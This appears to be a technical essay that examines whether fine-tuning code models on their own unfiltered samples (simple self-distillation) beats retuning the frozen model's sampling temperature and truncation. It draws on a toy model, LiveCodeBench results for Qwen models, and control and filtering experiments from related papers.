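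Sampling the survivors at T = 1.88 then gives the student's exact probabilities in every state, so every possible path is as likely as it is under the student. The normal form rules out such a match in general, but not for these states. The decoder is also ordinary, since it follows the default order in Debian's *llama-server*.

Raising the temperature further, to T = 2.091, improves the frozen toy model's score to about 14.1%. At very high temperatures, the surviving tokens become almost equally likely, so the chance of success approaches 2/3 at the root times 1/4 at the fork, or about 16.7%.

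The last row of the table is a bigger problem for the published comparison because it uses an ordinary global setting. At T = 1, temperature has no effect, so the order of the operations doesn't matter. Top-p = 0.55 keeps one token at a lock, three at the fork and three at the root, and the success rate is (0.390/0.719) × (0.148/0.572), or 14.0%. That is slightly above the student's published best, and it doesn't depend on the inferred probability. Zhang and colleagues didn't find it because the lowest top-p they tried was 0.65.

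### Giving the student a better decoder too

These results compare a retuned frozen toy model with a student whose top-p stays at 0.80. The student does better if its settings can change too. With temperature applied first, T = 3.4 and top-p = 0.55 leave three tokens at both the root and the fork but only the correct token at each lock, and the student succeeds about 19.5% of the time.

When both models are sampled with temperature applied first and the same top-p of 0.55, the student keeps an advantage because it can use a higher temperature. Raising the frozen model's temperature soon lets in more wrong tokens from the tail at its fork, but the student's fork has no tokens beyond the five that survived.

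The advantage disappears if both models truncate before applying temperature. A top-p of 0.40 on the frozen toy, or 0.45 on the student, keeps one token at a lock and two each at the root and the fork. The thresholds differ because training has already changed the student's probabilities. With this truncation, both models' success rates approach 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 at very high temperatures. The frozen toy also matches the student at any finite temperature if the toy's temperature is 0.9 times the student's.

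In this toy model, training helps a decoder that applies temperature before truncating, because training truncates the distribution in advance and later changes in temperature can't undo that. The published results don't support the stronger claim that no decoder on the frozen toy model can match the student.

### How far the toy resembles a language model

The fork in the toy model differs from the forks in code that Zhang and colleagues describe, where several continuations are viable, such as a loop or a recursive call. In the toy model, only one token at the fork is right and the rest fail. A higher temperature helps because the frozen model gives a wrong token more probability than the right one, and flattening the distribution makes that wrong token less likely to be sampled. If all the leading tokens at a fork could produce a correct program, spreading probability among them would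 do little for pass@1, though it might help pass@k.

The same feature makes the toy model easy to exploit. Suppose a rule takes the most likely token when its probability exceeds one half and otherwise takes the second most likely. It takes the most likely token at a lock and the second most likely at the fork and the root. Those are the right tokens, so the frozen toy model succeeds every time. The rule would be a poor way to write code. It works here because the person who chose it already knew which tokens were right, and tuning top-p on five known states has a milder version of the same problem. The 14.0% result is a valid counterexample to the claim that the frozen toy model can't reach 13.77%, but it doesn't mean that top-p = 0.55 is a good setting for a language model.

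The toy model's training temperature of 0.9 also sharpens the distribution slightly, whereas the headline run's temperature of 1.6 flattened it. The headline settings would leave at least three distractors at every lock in the toy model. Its clean locks therefore depend on settings that the researchers didn't use in the headline run.

Experiments on real models show that the order of temperature and truncation can matter a lot, but mostly at high temperatures. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had four models write long texts and another model grade them from 1 to 10. They tested several truncation rules, including min-p, which keeps every token with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. When they truncated first, min-p and two other adaptive rules kept their T = 1 quality up to T = 3, scoring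 4.1 to 4.6. When they applied temperature first, their scores fell to between 1.1 and 1.2.

Top-p, the rule used in the toy model, recovered only partly. Roush and colleagues attribute this to the distractors it keeps even at T = 1. In a larger set of ten models, it kept an average of 73 tokens per step, because it keeps many unlikely tokens whenever the model is uncertain. On a separate benchmark of structured writing tasks, truncating before applying the temperature raised the score of top-p = 0.95 at T = 1.5 from 1% to 25%.

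Truncating first prevented much of the damage from high temperatures, but the adaptive rules only kept the quality they had at T = 1. In the toy model, by contrast, raising the temperature after truncation increases the success rate, because a wrong token is the most likely one at two of the five steps. Whether a language model would gain similarly depends on how often its best token ranks second or third, and how often the tokens ranked around it are harmless.

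The order of temperature and truncation makes little difference at ordinary temperatures. La Rosa (2026) reversed the order for top-p and min-p in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, testing seven models on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy changed by at most 4 points at T = 0.7 and T = 1. Some of that change must be sampling noise, because the two orders define the same decoder at T = 1. La Rosa used top-p = 0.95, which removes much less of the distribution than the toy model's settings, so the experiment doesn't test the combination of strong truncation and high temperature that works in the toy model.

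The frozen toy model is also far more sensitive to temperature than the language model it is meant to illustrate. Its success rate falls from 8.3% to 0.3% as the temperature rises, while the frozen language model's pass@1 in the main experiment varied by only 2.2 points across the temperatures Zhang and colleagues tried.

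## Experiments on code: one fine-tuned model against a sweep of temperatures

Zhang and colleagues, who also produced the theorem and the toy model, fine-tuned six open models on the models' own unchecked programs and tested them on competitive-programming problems. For the four Qwen models, they then looked for a temperature at which the frozen model would do as well as the fine-tuned one, and found none. But the fine-tuned model's lead is large for only two of those four, and the search covered only some of what sampling settings can do.

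### Training and testing the students

Zhang and colleagues took the training problems from rStar-Coder, a dataset of competitive-programming tasks. They used only the problem statements, 10,168 after removing duplicates, and had each frozen model write one answer per problem. Four of the six models are from the Qwen3 family. Two are "instruct" models, which answer directly, and two are "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning first. Each kind comes in two sizes, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. The other two models are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B.

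The researchers trained the models in a conventional way, using the AdamW optimiser, batches of 32, and a learning rate that rose to 5 × 10⁻⁶ and then fell to 1 × 10⁻⁶. Instruct models trained for 2,500 steps and thinking models for 300. If each batch held 32 answers, the instruct models went through the whole dataset about eight times and the thinking models slightly less than once. The thinking models also learned from samples drawn at milder temperatures. Both this and their shorter training are reasons to expect them to change less.

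The main test was LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems sorted by release date. The researchers' version 6 set has 131 problems from February to May 2025, and version 5 has 374 from August 2024 to February 2025. Each model wrote ten programs per problem, from which the researchers estimated pass@1 and pass@5.

| Model | Pass@1, version 6 | Pass@5 on hard problems, version 6 | Pass@1, version 5 |
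|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 → 55.3 | 31.1 → 54.1 | 45.8 → 54.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 → 41.5 | 16.5 → 34.1 | 34.3 → 45.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 → 57.8 | 45.8 → 53.1 | 59.6 → 63.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 → 68.2 | 59.7 → 65.8 | 69.1 → 69.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 → 16.2 | 0.8 → 3.3 | 12.7 → 13.5 |

Each cell gives the frozen model's score, then the student's, in per cent. The two Qwen instruct models improved a lot on both versions. The thinking models gained 2 to 3 points on version 6, and the larger one's score barely changed on version 5.

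For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, pass@1 rose by 6.5 points on easy problems, 14.2 on medium and 15.3 on hard. The scores by difficulty imply that version 6 contains about 31 easy, 39 medium and 61 hard problems, in which case hard problems accounted for more than half of the overall gain. The fine-tuned model also scored slightly higher with one attempt per problem (55.3%) than the frozen model did with five (53.5%).

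Zhang and colleagues note that the Qwen models gained more at pass@5 than at pass@1, and they read this as a sign that training preserved the variety of the samples. Some of the difference is arithmetic. If the chance of solving a hard problem rises from 2% to 5%, pass@1 goes up by 3 points and pass@5 by 13, with no change in how varied the programs are. The pattern still counts against the simple explanation that training only made the model's sampling more conservative, because the samples would then repeat more often and extra attempts would help less.

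Llama does fit that explanation. Its pass@1 rose by 3.5 points, but its pass@5 rose by only 1.0 point overall and fell from 76.7% to 73.3% on easy problems.

### The temperature sweep

The headline gain of 12.9 points compares a student at a temperature chosen for it with a frozen model at its developer's recommended settings. A fairer comparison lets the frozen model have the best temperature too. Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison for the four Qwen models:

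| Model | Frozen, recommended settings | Frozen, best temperature | Student | Student's lead over best frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 | 43.5 | 55.3 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 | 35.7 | 41.5 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 55.6 | 57.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 67.1 | 68.2 | 1.1 |

For the last three models, the best frozen score is the student's score minus its published lead. Tuning the temperature added 1.0 to 1.7 points to each frozen model's score. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, that is less than a tenth of the gain from training. It is about a quarter of the gain for the smaller instruct model, a third for the smaller thinking model and nearly half for the larger thinking model.

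The frozen Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5% at every temperature tried. The fine-tuned model's lead was largest on hard problems, at 13.3 points for pass@1 and 19.4 for pass@5. The pass@5 lead is more informative, because a higher temperature should help most when a model has several attempts. Tuning the temperature raised the frozen model's pass@5 on hard problems only from 31.1% to about 34.7%, while the fine-tuned model reached 54.1%.

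### Why the baseline needs its own search

Language researchers learned some years ago to tune a baseline's temperature before crediting a new training method. One case involved generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce text that a second network can't distinguish from human writing. Lowering an ordinary language model's temperature makes its text better but less varied, so a GAN that produces good but repetitive text may be no better than an ordinary model at a lower temperature. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) therefore compared the models across a range of temperatures and found that the well-tuned ordinary language model beat the GANs it considered on both quality and diversity.

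A new method can pass this test. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) used the same sweep and found that its GAN scored slightly better than the ordinary model on one combined measure of quality and diversity, although another measure suggested that the ordinary model's samples were more diverse.

The second precedent is *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen et al., 2019), which studied training that samples translations from a model and reinforces those that earn high rewards. Because the model mostly samples translations it already assigns high probability, Choshen and colleagues predicted that training would shift more probability to the top tokens. They observed this "peakiness effect" in both simulations and full-scale translation systems. It raised the suspicion that some of the improvement came from a sharper distribution, which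 a lower temperature also produces.

*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) tested that suspicion by using temperature to make the distribution more or less peaked. Gains in BLEU, a standard score for translations, did not track how peaked the distribution was. One variant with rescaled rewards improved BLEU without making the distribution any more peaked than the unscaled version did. This is a looser precedent than the GAN study because the temperature varied during training, but it shows that a plausible explanation based on sharpening can be wrong.

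*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a more recent paper, compares Qwen3-1.7B before and after another kind of self-distillation, in which the model that guides the student has access to extra information. At T = 0.6 alone, training appears to help slightly, raising average accuracy from 34.0% to 35.3%. But at T = 1.0, the frozen model scored 38.1%, higher than the trained model at either temperature.

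Zhang and colleagues' sweep belongs to this tradition, and their two instruct models pass the test comfortably.

### What the sweep left fixed

Zhang and colleagues write that the remaining margins reflect changes "in ways no decoding configuration can replicate". In their figure caption, they refer more carefully to the best point in the evaluated sweep. They say they followed each model's recommended sampling settings and varied the temperature extensively. They apparently kept top-k and top-p fixed, at 20 and 0.8 for the Qwen instruct models and at 20 and 0.95 for the thinking models.

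Strict truncation limits what temperature can do. Suppose the frozen model gives one token a probability of 95% and another 5%. With top-p at 0.8, the decoder picks the first token at every temperature up to about 2.1, because that token still has at least 80% of the probability. Zhang and colleagues report that truncation usually leaves the frozen model with close to a single token to choose from. The flat curve may therefore be due as much to the top-p setting as to the model.

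The obvious next step would have been to vary top-p together with temperature. In the toy model, lowering top-p was enough for the frozen model to overtake the student's published best, so a search over temperature alone can miss a lot. A real model might not respond the same way, but the experiment would have taken little compute, and without it global settings are only partly explored.

The sweep also always applied temperature before truncation. It did not test the reverse order, token-level rules or whole-answer procedures.

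The most useful missing experiment is to run the frozen model through the two-stage decoder with the headline experiment's settings, which would take only 1,310 programs. If the student fit its training distribution perfectly, the frozen model would score 55.3%, apart from sampling noise. If the frozen model stayed near 43%, the student must have learned something beyond the altered distribution it trained on. Zhang and colleagues don't report this run, so we can't tell from the 11.8-point lead which is true.

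### Unequal settings before and after training

The comparisons in the first table don't all hold sampling constant, because Zhang and colleagues used different settings for the frozen models and the students:

| Model | Frozen model | Training samples | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | T 0.7, top-k 20, top-p 0.8 | T 1.6, top-k 20, top-p 0.8 | T 0.9, top-k 20, top-p 0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | T 0.7, top-k 20, top-p 0.8 | T 1.6, top-k 20, top-p 0.8 | T 1.1, top-k 20, top-p 0.8 |
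| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | T 0.6, top-k 20, top-p 0.95 | T 1.1, top-k 20, top-p 0.95 | T 0.7, top-k 20, top-p 0.95 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | T 0.6, top-k 20, top-p 0.95 | T 1.2, top-k 20, top-p 0.95 | T 0.7, top-k 20, top-p 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | T 0.9, top-p 0.8 | T 0.8, top-k 20, top-p 0.8 | T 0.7, top-k 20, top-p 0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | T 1.0, no truncation | T 1.2, no truncation | T 1.0, top-k 20, top-p 0.95 |

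For the Qwen models, temperature is the only sampling setting that differs between the frozen model and the student, and the sweep accounts for this by testing the frozen model at a range of temperatures. The differences in settings are harder to dismiss for Llama and GPT-OSS, and Zhang and colleagues report no margin for either over a frozen model with tuned sampling.

The Llama student was trained on samples drawn at temperature 0.8 and then run at 0.7. The product of the two gives an effective temperature of 0.56, well below the frozen model's 0.9. All the Qwen students had higher effective temperatures than their frozen models. Lower temperatures often help code models at pass@1 and hurt them over many attempts, which is roughly what happened to Llama. Its gain of 3.5 points could come largely from sampling at a lower temperature, and running the frozen model at about 0.56 would largely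 settle whether it does.

GPT-OSS-20B was sampled without truncation before training and with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95 afterwards. Any improvement therefore combines the effect of training with the effect of cutting off unlikely tokens at evaluation, which needs no training.

GPT-OSS would also have been the ideal test case. Its training samples were drawn without truncation, so a student that fit its target perfectly should behave exactly like the frozen model sampled at T = 1.2 with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. Standard software can run this global setting, so a clear gap between the frozen model's score at this setting and the student's score would be direct evidence that the student differs from its target.

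### How much of the lead could be luck or selection

Each problem on version 6 is worth about 0.76 percentage points, so the 1.1-point lead for Qwen3-30B-Thinking is less than one and a half problems, and the 11.8-point lead is more than fifteen. Zhang and colleagues publish no error bars, but their figures allow rough estimates of the error.

One source of error is random variation in the ten samples per problem. It is largest when a model solves many problems about half the time, and the gap between pass@1 and pass@5 limits how many such problems there can be. The resulting standard error is between 0.5 and 0.8 points for the frozen Qwen3-30B-Instruct, at most about 1.0 for its student, and at most about 1.3 for the difference between them. The student's large lead is far above 1.3 points, while both thinking models' leads are less than twice that limit.

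By the same estimate, if all eight temperatures in the sweep had the same true score and each measurement had a standard error of 0.8 points, the results would typically span about 2.3 points. The published span is 2.2, so the frozen model's best temperature may have scored highest only by chance. In that case, the student's true lead would be slightly larger than reported.

The gain would also vary with the choice of the 131 problems. If the change in success rate had a standard deviation of 30 points across problems, the standard error of the average would be 2.6 points, which is again small compared with the 11.8-point lead. The smaller instruct model's 5.8-point lead would be less secure on version 6 alone, but that model's gain over the recommended settings was larger on version 5, at 11.4 points.

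The frozen scores for Qwen3-30B-Thinking are also inconsistent. The scores by difficulty were 99.8%, 73.0% and 41.5%, which average to about 64.7% when weighted by the difficulty split that fits the other rows in the results table, but the published overall score is 66.1%. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, and the 1.4-point discrepancy is larger than the student's lead over the best frozen setting.

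The choice of checkpoint and temperatures could also favour the students. Zhang and colleagues saved ten checkpoints of each instruct model and six of each thinking model, but they give no rule for choosing the one behind the main results. The training and evaluation temperatures differ from model to model, which suggests some tuning, and the researchers mention no separate set of problems for it. In their side experiments, including one with a very high training temperature, they report the combination of checkpoint and temperature that scored best on version 6 itself.

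Picking the best of many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. Among 100 equally good configurations with a standard error of 1.0 point, the top score would be about 2.5 points too high. The frozen model's best score is inflated in the same way, but its search varied only temperature. Selection might therefore explain all of either thinking model's lead and a modest part of the instruct models' leads. If the tuning used only version 6, the version 5 scores should be less affected, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct still gained 8.5 points on version 5. The published sweep results cover only version 6, so the lead over a tuned frozen model can't be checked on version 5.

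### Output length

Zhang and colleagues don't report how long the answers were before and after training. An instruct model can reason within its answer, so the fine-tuned model might score higher because it learned to write more before committing to a program. The gain would still be real, but each answer would take more compute, and other comparisons would be useful, such as asking the frozen model to show more of its working.

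Fine-tuning can change output length. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average output grew from 9,200 to 10,600 tokens at T = 0.7. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's grew from 22,800 to 43,400 at T = 0.6, while its accuracy fell from 75.4% to 65.8%. That method differs from SSD, so the figures don't predict what happened to Apple's students, but they are a good reason to measure length.

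### Replications

The closest thing to an independent replication is in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model on its explanations of past attempts and compared this method with several baselines, including SSD. They tested Qwen3.5-4B as a software agent that reads and edits files and runs commands on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The frozen model solved 44.2% of them and the SSD student 47.0%.

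SSD should work by training on samples from an altered distribution. For this version, Light and colleagues drew two attempts per training task at T = 1.0 and top-p 1.0, which leaves the distribution unaltered. The average update should therefore be zero at the start, so the improvement of 2.8 points is slightly puzzling.

The difference could be due to chance, since it amounts to 14 issues and a single run over 500 issues has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The training text also included end-of-turn markers supplied by the software that ran the agent rather than by the model, and learning to produce those could change when the model stops. Random drift from training on a finite set of attempts could also have helped. The result neither confirms nor contradicts Apple's, because the recipe, the task and the model were all different. Light and colleagues also compare their student with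 only a single score for the frozen model, so the experiment doesn't test whether changing how the frozen model is sampled would have the same effect.

Other developers have built tools for SSD. Amirani Labs' *mlx-ssd* runs the method on Apple's processors. Hugging Face's *SSD Trainer* includes a script that can evaluate either a frozen model or a student on LiveCodeBench version 6, with temperature, top-k and top-p as options. No published replication appears to have repeated the temperature sweep, varied the truncation or tried a two-stage decoder on the frozen model.

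Zhang, Bai and colleagues released their evaluation code and three of the students (both instruct versions of Qwen3 and the smaller thinking model) in the code repository *Simple Self-Distillation* (2026). The model card for Apple's *SimpleSD-30B-instruct* lists the same training and evaluation settings as the headline experiment. Others can therefore measure the students' output lengths and run new decoders on the corresponding frozen models without repeating the fine-tuning.

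## Control experiments: what training does beyond copying the altered distribution

Experiments that change the training samples help show whether the student's 11.8-point lead comes from a sampling setting that the sweep missed or from an effect of fine-tuning beyond copying the altered distribution. Under ideal fit, training on unaltered samples should change nothing, and training on samples drawn at another temperature without truncation should change only the temperature. Any other change must come from the training process.

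### Unaltered samples

Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers, sampled at T = 1 without truncation (*On-Policy Distillation*, 2025). The prompts came from Tulu 3, an open collection of chat and instruction data. The model's score on IF-eval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell at every practical learning rate. In a related experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-8B on mixes of company documents and its own chat answers. No mix preserved the model's original IF-eval score, not even one made up entirely of its own answers.

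Thinking Machines suggest that the cause is the finite size of each batch. Suppose two tokens are equally likely in some context and a batch contains 32 draws from it. The expected split is 16 to 16, but 19 to 13 is common, and training on that batch raises the first token's probability. The next batch moves the student back toward equal probabilities on average, but it adds a random error of its own. With unlimited fresh samples, the student would fluctuate around the frozen model's distribution by an amount that grows with the learning rate.

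A fixed set of answers weakens that pull, because most contexts occur in it only once or not at all. A student that has drifted also writes text the frozen model would rarely write, so it encounters more contexts that the data doesn't cover. When the researchers reduced the learning rate linearly to zero, the decline in IF-eval levelled off, but the score did not recover before training ended.

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) supports the idea that training on stale samples harms the model. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on its own correct, reasonably short answers to mathematics problems. One version drew new answers from the current model throughout training, while the other used a fixed set made with the same procedure and the same number of questions. The new answers preserved accuracy, but the fixed set reduced it substantially.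 The two versions differed only in how fresh the answers were, but both filtered them, so this isn't a pure test of unaltered samples.

Training on unaltered samples doesn't always do visible harm. *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026) repeatedly trained a small language model on its own generated text and measured its loss on real text. The loss rose by only about 0.0001 per round when the text was sampled at T = 1, and about 90 times as fast at T = 0.7. This fits the theory, since repeated training on low-temperature samples keeps sharpening the distribution, while training on T = 1 samples causes only drift.

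The trained model therefore doesn't exactly match the distribution it was trained on, even in the simplest case, but the departures in these experiments are harmless or harmful. Light and colleagues did see a 2.8-point gain after training a software agent on unaltered samples, but that could easily be chance. Such drift is unlikely to explain a double-digit gain in coding, though a test of instruction following can't rule it out. The right control is to train Apple's model on its own unaltered answers to Apple's programming problems.

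### Samples that differ only in temperature

Zhang and colleagues ran that control as part of a larger grid. They trained versions of Qwen3-30B-Instruct on samples drawn without truncation at temperatures of 0.5, 0.7, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and tested each at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. To save computation, they used fewer training steps than in the main experiment. Pass@1 depended mostly on the product of the training and evaluation temperatures. A quadratic function of that product accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores, and it peaked where the product was near 1.2.

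We would expect this pattern if the trained model fit its training distribution perfectly. Training at temperature 2.0 and sampling at 0.6 should then be equivalent to training at 1.5 and sampling at 0.8, because both are equivalent to sampling the frozen model at 1.2. The unexplained quarter of the variance isn't necessarily evidence against this, since noise alone would account for it if the scores had a standard deviation of 2 points and each measurement had a standard error of 1 point.

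The R² does not measure whether the students are better than the frozen model. If every student scored five points more than the frozen model at the matching temperature, the scores would follow the product just as closely. Testing for an improvement requires comparing the students with the frozen model directly, and their published curves differ. The frozen model stayed between 41.3% and 43.5% throughout its sweep, while the students' scores rose to a peak and fell below the 42.4% baseline outside a limited range.

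Under ideal fit, the two curves should coincide wherever they cover the same temperatures, if both are evaluated with the same truncation. This holds even with top-p at evaluation because, before truncation, the student's distribution already matches the frozen model's at the product temperature. The sweep apparently kept top-p at 0.8, but for the grid Zhang and colleagues specify only that the training samples were not truncated. A looser top-p for the grid at evaluation would give temperature more influence, which could explain the difference in shape even under ideal fit.

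Some cells of the grid would make good direct tests. A student trained at 1.0 and sampled at 0.7, and another trained at 0.7 and sampled at 1.0, should both match the frozen model at its recommended temperature of 0.7, which scores 42.4% with the recommended truncation. A clearly higher score for the student trained at 1.0 would show that fine-tuning on these prompts helps for some reason other than temperature. Zhang and colleagues discuss the overall curve but don't make this comparison.

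Truncating the training samples raised the scores further. The best student in this shorter search trained on samples drawn at T = 2.0 with top-k 10 and scored 49.7% at an evaluation temperature of 1.1, more than any student trained without truncation. Zhang and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that truncation adds something beyond temperature, but a decoder can also truncate the frozen model's distribution. If those samples used no top-p, an ideally fitted student would equal the frozen model at T = 2.2 with top-k 10 and the same evaluation top-p. Ordinary software can run that setting, but Zhang and colleagues almost certainly never tried it, because their sweep of the frozen model fixed top-k at 20.

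In *Internalize the Temperature*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared changing a model's temperature through training with changing it through sampling. They studied models whose outputs had become too similar during reinforcement learning. They trained each model to match its own full next-token distribution at T = 1.2 instead of single tokens sampled from it, which removes one source of random error. In a smaller model that they examined closely, the distribution became flatter, but the ten most likely tokens hardly changed.

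They then resumed reinforcement learning and compared the result with simply drawing the reinforcement learning samples at T = 1.2, without changing the weights first.

| Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 29.4% | 34.3% |
| Sampling at T = 1.2 when training resumed | 30.9% | 35.9% |
| Training the temperature into the weights first | 31.5% | 36.6% |

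Yang and colleagues conclude that the flatter weights are a better starting point for further training. But raising the sampling temperature alone produced about 70% of the improvement in both models, and three of the five benchmarks are short competition exams, where a few answers can shift the average. The comparison also doesn't show how either approach would affect a model that isn't trained further. It suggests that training on full distributions can copy a modest temperature change without reordering the most likely tokens.

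### Samples that are mostly gibberish

In an Apple experiment, fine-tuning Qwen3-30B-Instruct on its own samples improved it even when most of those samples contained no extractable code. Zhang and colleagues sampled the model at T = 2.0 with no truncation and fine-tuned it on everything it produced. About 62% of the answers had no extractable code. Others began as sensible Python but degenerated into a jumble of languages, in one case by line 13. The fine-tuned model reached 48.1% at pass@1 and 64.0% at pass@5, compared with 42.4% and 53.5% for the frozen model at its recommended settings.

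Zhang and colleagues tested ten checkpoints at ten evaluation temperatures, always with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. Of the 100 combinations, 62 beat the frozen model's 42.4%. The reported score is the highest of the 100, so luck probably inflates it by a point or two. But several neighbouring combinations scored within about 2 points of it, so luck can't explain the whole gain.

They conclude that program correctness might not be the main source of the improvement, and the run supports that well. In their explanation, high-temperature samples reshape the token probabilities, and truncation at evaluation then removes the unlikely tokens. But a decoder can do both of these things to the frozen model. Because the training samples had no truncation, ideal fit translates each evaluation temperature into a frozen one:

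| Student's evaluation temperature | Matching temperature for the frozen model | Student's pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.1 | 1.6 to 2.2 | Includes the best results |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 48.1%, the highest |
| 1.3 | 2.6 | Below 42.4% |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | Lower still |

The frozen model at T = 1.8, top-k 20 and top-p 0.95 should therefore also score about 48%. Zhang and colleagues don't state the range of their frozen sweep in the text. If the sweep stopped below 1.6, the frozen model might do just as well at 1.8, in which case a better sampling setting would have given the same gain without fine-tuning. If the sweep went beyond 1.8, the frozen model scored at most 43.5% there, which would be evidence that the student departs from its target, though not conclusive evidence, because no frozen run in the paper matches both the student's temperature and its truncation.

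The scores by difficulty make a pure temperature effect less plausible. At pass@1, the student gained 6.8 points on easy problems, 2.2 on medium and 7.3 on hard. Zhang and colleagues say the gains were concentrated on hard problems, which is true at pass@5 but not at pass@1. The frozen model already solved easy problems in 84.5% of attempts, and raising its temperature from 0.7 to 1.8 while loosening its truncation would be unlikely to make it more reliable on them.

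The final training loss, 11.29, is another reason to doubt ideal fit. A model that spread its probability evenly over Qwen3's vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11.9 per token. If 11.29 is the usual per-token average, no more than about one training token in twenty could have been easy to predict, unless the student did worse than uniform guessing on the rest. So nearly all the training must have been on stretches of near-random text, which a student never produces when it writes a normal program.

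The student's behaviour deep inside a working program therefore depended largely on how the training generalised. The student may have learned only part of the flattening. If so, its best score would correspond to sampling the frozen model at a temperature between 0.9 and 1.8. A sweep that started near the recommended 0.7 is more likely to have covered that range.

The best student in the stress test also had a temperature product of 1.8, while scores in the grid peaked at about 1.2. The grid's shorter training doesn't explain the difference, because students trained at 2.0 for fewer steps should be less flattened and so need higher evaluation temperatures, not lower ones. Different truncation at evaluation might explain it. If it doesn't, training changed something that the temperature product doesn't capture.

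*Ambient LLMs* (2026) did find that poor samples hurt training. Its experiment on a small collection of Shakespeare's text used samples drawn at temperatures from 1/6 to 10. Low temperatures produced repetitive text and high ones random text, and ordinary training gave worse results at both extremes. With an objective designed for such samples, results worsened much more slowly. The contrast with Apple's result may come from how the students were used. A student with a flattened distribution predicts clean text poorly, but sampling from it at a lower temperature with truncation can undo much of the flattening.

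The stress test is moderately good evidence that fine-tuning did more than change the temperature. Running the frozen model at T = 1.8 with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95 would be a much more conclusive test, and it needs no special decoder.

### Samples that pass a filter

Filtering the samples changes the question. Suppose a model writes answer y with probability p(y), and training keeps only answers that pass a check. The target then becomes

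q(y) = p(y) / P(pass) for answers that pass, and q(y) = 0 for the rest,

where P(pass) is the chance that an answer passes. The formula resembles truncation, but the cut depends on the check instead of the model's probabilities. Two programs can be equally likely under the model while only one of them runs. No temperature, top-k or top-p setting contains the information needed to keep that one and discard the other.

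Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, measured how much this information matters. They first trained Qwen3-14B on 111 reference projects to write a complete project for the Godot game engine from a short description. The model then wrote eight candidates for each training description, and a strict check kept those that the engine launched without any parsing, loading or resource error. The researchers added these to the training data, retrained from the original model and repeated the process. They tested each model on 25 descriptions of types of game that were not in its training data.

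| Training data | Projects that launched cleanly | Tasks with a clean launch in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Reference projects only | 8.8% | 84% |
| With 67 duplicated reference projects | 5.6% | 84% |
| With 67 samples that passed a lenient check | 8.6% | 84% |
| With 67 samples that passed the strict check | 13.6% | 88% |
| Strict check, second round | 30.9% | 100% |
| Strict check, third round | 42.2% | 100% |

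The lenient check only required the engine to open the project and quit, and it ignored parsing errors. It accepted 887 of 888 candidates, of which 73 also passed the strict check. Passing the strict check provides about 3.6 bits of information, because it narrows the candidates by a factor of 12, while passing the lenient check provides less than 0.002 bits. Replacing the strict check with the lenient one erased the whole first-round gain, although the number of added samples stayed the same.

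The lenient version is close to SSD, since its check removed almost nothing. Zhou and colleagues drew the samples at T = 0.7, top-p 0.8 and top-k 20, which altered the distribution, but the student didn't improve. This is only weak evidence against Apple's result because the setups differ. Apple used about 10,000 samples, with no reference answers mixed in, and its successful instruct runs on Qwen models flattened the distribution, whereas Zhou's settings sharpen it.

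Zhou and colleagues also varied the filter's accuracy on introductory programming problems. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,300 of its own programs and controlled how many were correct. The score rose by 7.39 points when all the programs were correct, 3.59 when half were, and 1.89 when a quarter were. The gain was almost exactly proportional to the share of correct programs, which implies that wrong programs contributed roughly nothing. Discarding some correct programs did not measurably reduce the gain as long as enough correct ones remained for the training set.

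The same process can't explain SSD's 12.9-point gain, because nothing in SSD favours correct programs over equally likely wrong ones. If both sets of results hold up, filtered and unfiltered self-training improve models in different ways. Changing a sampling setting might reproduce the effects of unfiltered self-training, but it doesn't supply the information about which samples are correct that filtered self-training uses.

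Other experiments found similar benefits from filtering. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) trained a model on its own revisions of earlier answers. Without a filter, the model scored 52.9%, below the original model's first attempts. Keeping only correct revisions raised the score to 63.0%. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) trained a model to learn from a version of itself that had also seen a candidate answer. This method gained 5.2 points without filters and another 5.0 with two filters, a form of pseudo-verification and a consensus requirement. Since the method uses no outside data, a whole-answer procedure could in principle use the same signals without training.

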